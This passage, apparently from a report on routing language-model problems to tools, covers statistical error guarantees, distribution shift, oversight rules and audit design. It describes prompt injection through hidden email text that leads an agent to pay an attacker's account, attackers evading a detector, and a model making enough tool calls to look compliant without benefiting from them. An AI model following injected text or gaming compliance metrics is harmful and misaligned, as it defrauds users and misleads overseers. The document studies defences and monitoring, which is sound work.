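A change in the mix of problems breaks exchangeability, but the effect depends on which rate the guarantee bounds. In the harder batch from the first section, a bound on the unrouted error rate would have failed, but a bound on the miss rate would have held because the problems that needed the tool still resembled the earlier ones. If problems become hard for a reason that the signal doesn't detect, the miss rate rises too.

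*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how much the guarantee weakens when the problems change. The average loss is at most the original bound, α, plus the total variation distance between the old and new problem distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With a distance of 0.1, a bound of 1% becomes 11%. Developers rarely know this distance, so they usually have to recalibrate on new labelled problems.

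Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and used them on another, such as Natural Questions. The error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold using feedback on the answers given didn't reduce that number. In the *RouteNLP* tests, the rate of bad answers that the system kept rose to 8.1% when the subject area changed.

A stricter monitor stayed within the limit in all 16 of Kotte's transfers, but it needed the right answer to every question, including those it withheld. A router with the same requirement would have to run the tool on every problem, which would defeat the purpose of routing. Audits after deployment can check a random sample instead.

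The old bound doesn't apply to a new version of the model, even if it is better overall, so a new bound has to be computed from new labels. A new version of the tool doesn't affect the bound on unaided answers, but it can change the error rate on problems sent to the tool. The same is true of the largest model in a cascade. During their pilot, Guo and colleagues replaced theirs with GPT-4o-mini for some queries without retraining the router. This didn't affect which answers the smaller models kept, but it could have affected the accuracy of answers to the queries they passed on.

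A statistical guarantee is less reliable if the developer also used the calibration problems to choose the router. Suppose a developer tests 20 routers whose error rates are all exactly at the limit and keeps one that passes at 95% confidence. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To avoid this, the developer can choose a router on one set of problems and test it on another, or correct for the number of routers tried. With 20 routers, the correction raises the number of problems a router must answer without error, to show that its error rate is below 1%, from 299 to 597.

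Choosing the limit after seeing the results causes the same trouble. Sun and colleagues highlight the 45% limit, where both their method and a competing one passed on all three benchmarks. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover a limit chosen by looking at which limits pass.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A guarantee on the overall error rate can hold even when the error rate in one group of problems is far above the limit. Rahman and colleagues studied this for the individual fields that an agent fills in when it calls a tool. An agent paying an invoice, for example, fills in an amount and an account number, and hidden text in an email may trick it into using an attacker's account. A detector scores each field for signs of such influence, and a threshold on the score determines which fields go through.

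If a group makes up a share p of all fields, limiting the overall error rate to α still allows an error rate of up to α/p within that group. Fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit could let through harmful changes in about 8% of them. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked destination field got through.

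The researchers used conformal risk control to set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit, harmful changes got through in 0.0% to 0.3% of destination fields across six models. The limit holds on average if the calibration fields and later fields of the same type are exchangeable. A second guarantee, that the limit holds with high probability, also assumes that the fields are independent, which may not be true when several come from the same task.

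This protection depends on having enough examples of each type. There were only about 91 fields for passwords and other credentials across all the models, while a 1% guarantee at 95% confidence requires about 300. The researchers therefore grouped credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee applies only to the group as a whole.

The usefulness of the guarantee again depended on the quality of the signal. When attackers avoided copying text that the detector could match, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than guessing. After recalibration, the error rate stayed within a 2% limit, but the system blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

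The same need for data arises if a router's bound has to hold for every type of problem. To support "miss rate below 1%" separately for ten types, a developer needs 299 problems of each type that needed the tool, and the router must miss none of them. If one problem in ten needs the tool, the developer has to label about 29,900 problems in total.

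## Writing a routing requirement for oversight

A regulator, a customer or a company's safety team may want to set terms for a router that someone else built. They could require a tool call for certain kinds of problems, require answers to pass a check before release, limit the error rate, or leave the decision to the model and audit the results. These options are ordered from least to most reliant on the model's judgement of itself. All four are proposals. Existing rules for automated cars, aircraft and high-risk AI contain parts of them, but none refers to a language model's decision to call a tool.

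### Four forms of requirement

Under *mandatory tool use*, software outside the model sends every problem in a specified class to the tool, however confident the model is. The class might be every multiplication that ends up on an invoice. A developer can show compliance with logs that contain a tool call for each problem in the class, plus a test of the software that recognises the class. The drawback is that the tool is called even for problems the model would have got right. Errors still get through if a problem falls outside the class, if the software fails to recognise one that belongs to it, or if the model gives the tool the wrong input or misuses the result.

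*Release after a check* lets the model answer first but withholds any answer that fails. The evidence is a proof or test of the checker, a demonstration that no answer can bypass it, and a batch of planted wrong answers that it rejects. The check takes extra computation and also withholds right answers that it can't confirm, which were common in the Lean system described earlier. It can still release a correct answer to a misread problem.

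This rule conflicts with products that show text early. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still using tools. A provider subject to the rule would have to hold that text back, or at least label it as unchecked.

A requirement for *a bounded error rate* has to specify which rate it limits. A limit on the miss rate suits a buyer who worries that hard problems will bypass the tool, while a limit on the unrouted error rate suits someone who has to rely on the answers the model gives without the tool. The evidence is a test on independently labelled problems, with the model version, threshold and sample size fixed beforehand. Most of the work is in labelling the problems. The rule still allows some errors, and these may all fall on one kind of problem.

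*The model's own judgement with later audit* takes the least work before deployment, but it provides evidence only after wrong answers have reached people, so it suits work that someone can still correct, such as drafts. The number of tool calls is poor evidence of compliance, because a model can make about the right number without benefiting from them, as GPT-5.5 did with web search.

### Who recognises the listed class

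Something still has to decide whether each request belongs to the listed class. This is another routing decision, but it is easier than predicting whether the model will fail, because the answer doesn't depend on the model. A person can tell that a request involves multiplication without doing the multiplication, and that label stays valid when the developer replaces the model. Recognising a kind of problem also takes much less skill than solving it, as the experiment with four solvers showed.

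The simplest recogniser ignores the request. An invoicing program, for example, can always fill its total field from the calculator, whatever the model writes. A rule that looks for digits and a multiplication sign is also easy to inspect, but it would miss "a gross of pens at two euros each", where the number 144 never appears. A trained classifier would catch more of these wordings, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Asking the model means relying on its self-assessment again, though only about the type of problem.

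A contract could also define the class by the output, for example by requiring that every number on an invoice either appear in the order or come from the calculator. A short program can check this without access to the correct numbers.

Suppose all 1,000 problems in the running example belong to the class and the recogniser misses 2% of them. The model then answers 20 problems alone and, if these are no harder than the rest, gets two wrong. The earlier router left ten errors but made only 270 calls, against 980 here.

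### Transition demands in automated cars

Car regulations already require a machine to detect its own limits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver. The UN treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first came into force in January 2021.

Paragraph 5.4.1 of the regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which the driver has to take over. It must then issue a *transition demand*, a signal telling the driver to do so. Read literally, this requires a miss rate of zero, which no number of test drives could establish. The regulation makes the duty more practical by tying it to conditions that sensors and inspectors can check:

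- The manufacturer declares the types of situation that will trigger a demand. They include planned events, such as a motorway exit, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.
- The system can operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. If this or another operating condition no longer holds, the system must normally issue a demand at once.
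- The system continuously checks for faults and confirms how far its sensors can see. For a top speed of 60 km/h, the declared range ahead must be at least 46 metres, and inspectors test whether the vehicle achieves it.

A comparable rule for multiplication would require the developer to declare the longest numbers the model may multiply alone. Software would send anything longer to the calculator, and an inspector would test the model up to the declared length. The model wouldn't have to judge its own ability, but mistakes within the declared length would still get through.

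The regulation also covers failed handovers. The system treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. A routing requirement needs a similar fallback, such as withholding the answer, for when a tool doesn't respond.

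Each car records its transition demands, with the reason, time and software version. If the system fails to issue a demand when it should, the recorder shows this only indirectly, through events such as the driver overriding the system, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision. Because of this missing-label problem, manufacturers must monitor incidents on the road and report critical ones. They must also show that the system adds no risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so that a good average can't hide a dangerous one. A router's misses lead to errors such as a wrong invoice total, which are harder to notice than a collision, so finding them takes a deliberate search.

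### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers sometimes want to use software that they can't fully verify. *Runtime assurance* pairs it with a monitor that watches it as it runs and switches to a trusted backup if necessary. The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which researchers introduced to protect an experimental controller. Simplex combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch that gives control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which it can't recover.

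ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers this approach as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. In the standard's design, a safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function works incorrectly or pushes the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages it and starts a recovery function. The standard guides companies seeking to show that an uncrewed aircraft is safe.

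The monitor can be much less capable than what it monitors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) begins with a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a steep turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. That system couldn't have flown the training mission. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain below, so it didn't have to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

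Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to components that learn from data. Such a component "may still contain surprises", but the surrounding design should keep them from affecting safety, and ideally engineers would prove that it does.

For routing, the model is the complex function, a checker is the monitor, and the tool or a refusal is the recovery function. The comparison works for multiplication or a formal proof, where a simple program can detect errors. It fails for Marie Meurdrac's birthplace, because no simple measurement shows that the answer is wrong the way altitude shows that an aircraft is too low. The monitor also has to act before anyone relies on an answer or an agent does something irreversible.

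OpenAI has released a product with some of these features. Its notes for September 2026 describe monitoring GPT-6 Astra for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. This monitoring can pause or stop the conversation. But the entry doesn't describe the monitor as simple or verified, the properties that make runtime assurance trustworthy.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring and some built into regulated products. An ordinary invoicing assistant probably isn't high-risk. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Articles 8 to 15, as amended in July 2026.

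Article 14 requires a system's design to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Handing a problem to a calculator or solver doesn't satisfy this duty, because the overseer must be a person. One provision resembles a mandatory check for a listed class of cases. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, its user may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

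Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it. They may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require these, and it sets no numerical limit. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to connect such legal terms with machine learning research.

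These articles therefore apply to routing only indirectly. A router in a high-risk system is part of that system, so its misses lower the accuracy that the provider has to declare. But neither article requires the system to call a tool or the provider to report a separate miss rate. In the running example, if the tool is perfect, the provider could declare 99% accuracy without mentioning that the router failed to send the tool a tenth of the problems that needed it.

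Other parts of the Act would support a more specific rule. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, and one of those metrics could be the miss rate. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which could include routing decisions. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. That arguably covers a router that retrains on its own logs, which don't identify its misses. The Commission could say so in the guidelines the Act requires it to issue on these articles.

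None of these duties applies yet. The amending act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets them to take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

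### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". The router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, so it didn't hand problems to a verified tool. But its choice depended partly on the need for tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), along with the conversation's type and complexity and explicit requests to think hard.

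OpenAI kept training the router on signals including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Switching and preferences are weak evidence of a miss, because a user who doesn't notice that 10314 is wrong has no reason to switch.

The launch went badly. Many people blamed the router for disappointing answers, and many had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI then gradually reduced the router's role:

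- **October 2025:** OpenAI had been using the router to send conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models. After further training, it sent them to the fast model instead, which it said now handled them equally well, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.
- **December 2025:** It removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free and Go plans. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's explanation that this was "to maximize choice".
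- **September 2026:** It retired this switching for the Plus and Pro plans too. The announcement gives no reason and no figure for how often the router had chosen well.

These users can still choose more reasoning, and ChatGPT can still switch models automatically "for safety purposes". For Plus and Pro users, OpenAI has moved towards mandatory routing for a particular class of requests and left other decisions to the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* connects the December change to people's preference for fast answers, even when slower ones are better. The change doesn't show that the router was inaccurate.

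### The dispute over mandatory calls

Mandatory calls don't require an estimate of the model's ability or labels for which problems need the tool. An auditor can check compliance from logs, and a harder mix of problems doesn't produce more misses. The calls may also cost less than the errors they prevent. In the earlier invoice example, this is true whenever a call costs less than 1.37 euros.

The objections concern cost, delay and tool failure. A calculator is fast, but a solver can take an hour on a single formula. Users care about much shorter delays too. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's standard thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. If every answer requires a tool call, a tool outage stops the whole service.

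Mandatory calls can increase errors, because the model may misstate the problem or misread the result. The table compares mandatory calls with the router for 1,000 problems, assuming the tool route fails equally often on all kinds of problem.

| Failure rate of the tool route | Errors with mandatory calls | Errors with the router |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 13 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 |
| 8% | 80 | 32 |

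Mandatory tool calls produce fewer errors only if the tool route fails less than 1.37% of the time, which is the router's error rate on the problems it leaves to the model. A calculator given bare multiplication problems should easily meet this condition. The tool route may not meet it on word problems, as the earlier experiment with required calculator calls showed.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which problems belong on the list. Before adding a class of problems, a regulator could ask for the measured success rate of the whole tool route, including the model's part in it. The rule should also cover outages, when the system could either withhold answers to protect accuracy or release them with a warning to keep the service running.

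### An audit with numbers

Enforcing a limit on the unrouted error rate requires regular audits, because ordinary logs don't record which unaided answers were wrong. The following design is a proposal. Suppose a billing assistant handles 100,000 calculations a month in the same proportions as the running example, so 27,000 go to the calculator and the model answers 73,000 alone. The customer's contract limits the unrouted error rate to 2%.

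1. Software outside the model selects 5,000 of the unaided answers at random each month. It does so after the model has answered, so the model can't treat those problems differently.
2. The software sends the same problems to the calculator and records both answers, along with the versions of the model, router and tool.
3. Someone independent of the developer examines every disagreement.
4. The auditor counts the confirmed errors and applies a rule that both sides agreed in advance.

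The independent review is necessary because the tool route makes mistakes too. If the tool route fails 2% of the time, it will disagree with about 100 of the model's right answers in the sample, while the model will have made only about 70 errors. Comparing answers also won't reveal mistakes that the model and the tool route share, so the auditor should work through some of the matching answers by hand.

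The rule could be as follows, using an exact binomial test at 95% confidence in each direction.

| Confirmed errors in 5,000 | Conclusion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 83 or fewer | The error rate is below 2% | Continue |
| 84 to 117 | The result is unclear | Send more problems to the tool and audit a new sample |
| 118 or more | The error rate is above 2% | Call the tool every time until a recalibrated router passes |

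Suppose the auditor confirms 71 errors, or 1.4%. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1% to 1.8%, and the router passes. But that interval corresponds to about 800 to 1,300 wrong answers that month, so the customer should decide whether that number is acceptable before agreeing to a 2% limit. The audit takes 7% as many calls as sending all 73,000 problems to the calculator. If calls are very cheap, it may be better to send every problem to the calculator and drop the router.

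A good router fails fewer audits when the sample is larger. With a sample of 5,000, a router with a 1.4% error rate has about a 96% chance of passing each audit. With a sample of 2,000, it would be allowed at most 29 errors and would pass only about two times in three. Even with 5,000, it has more than a one-in-three chance of at least one unclear result over twelve months, so an unclear result shouldn't shut it down.

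To also estimate the miss rate, the auditor has to sample the problems that went to the calculator and have the model answer them alone. Suppose about 9,000 of the 27,000 turn out to have needed the tool. The 71 errors imply about 1,040 misses among all the unaided answers, so the model missed roughly 1,040 of the 10,040 problems that needed the tool, or 10%. As in the running example, this assumes the model always gives the same unaided answer to a problem.

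A monthly total can take weeks to reveal a sudden change, so the contract could add a daily limit. The sample contains about 167 problems a day, which should include two or three errors. If the problems became as hard as those in the harder batch, where the unrouted error rate was 11%, the daily sample would include about 19 errors. A limit of ten errors a day would almost certainly detect that change on the first day and would almost never cause a false alarm at the usual rate.

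Some changes should require recalibration without waiting for errors. The contract could list a new model version, a changed prompt or temperature, a different threshold, and a new type of problem. A new version of the tool should prompt a new test of the tool route. The developer may not know about every change, so the daily sample should continue even when nothing appears to have changed. When OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's standard thinking time on 10 January 2026, it also lowered the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February. A rule that relied only on announced changes would have missed this for 25 days.
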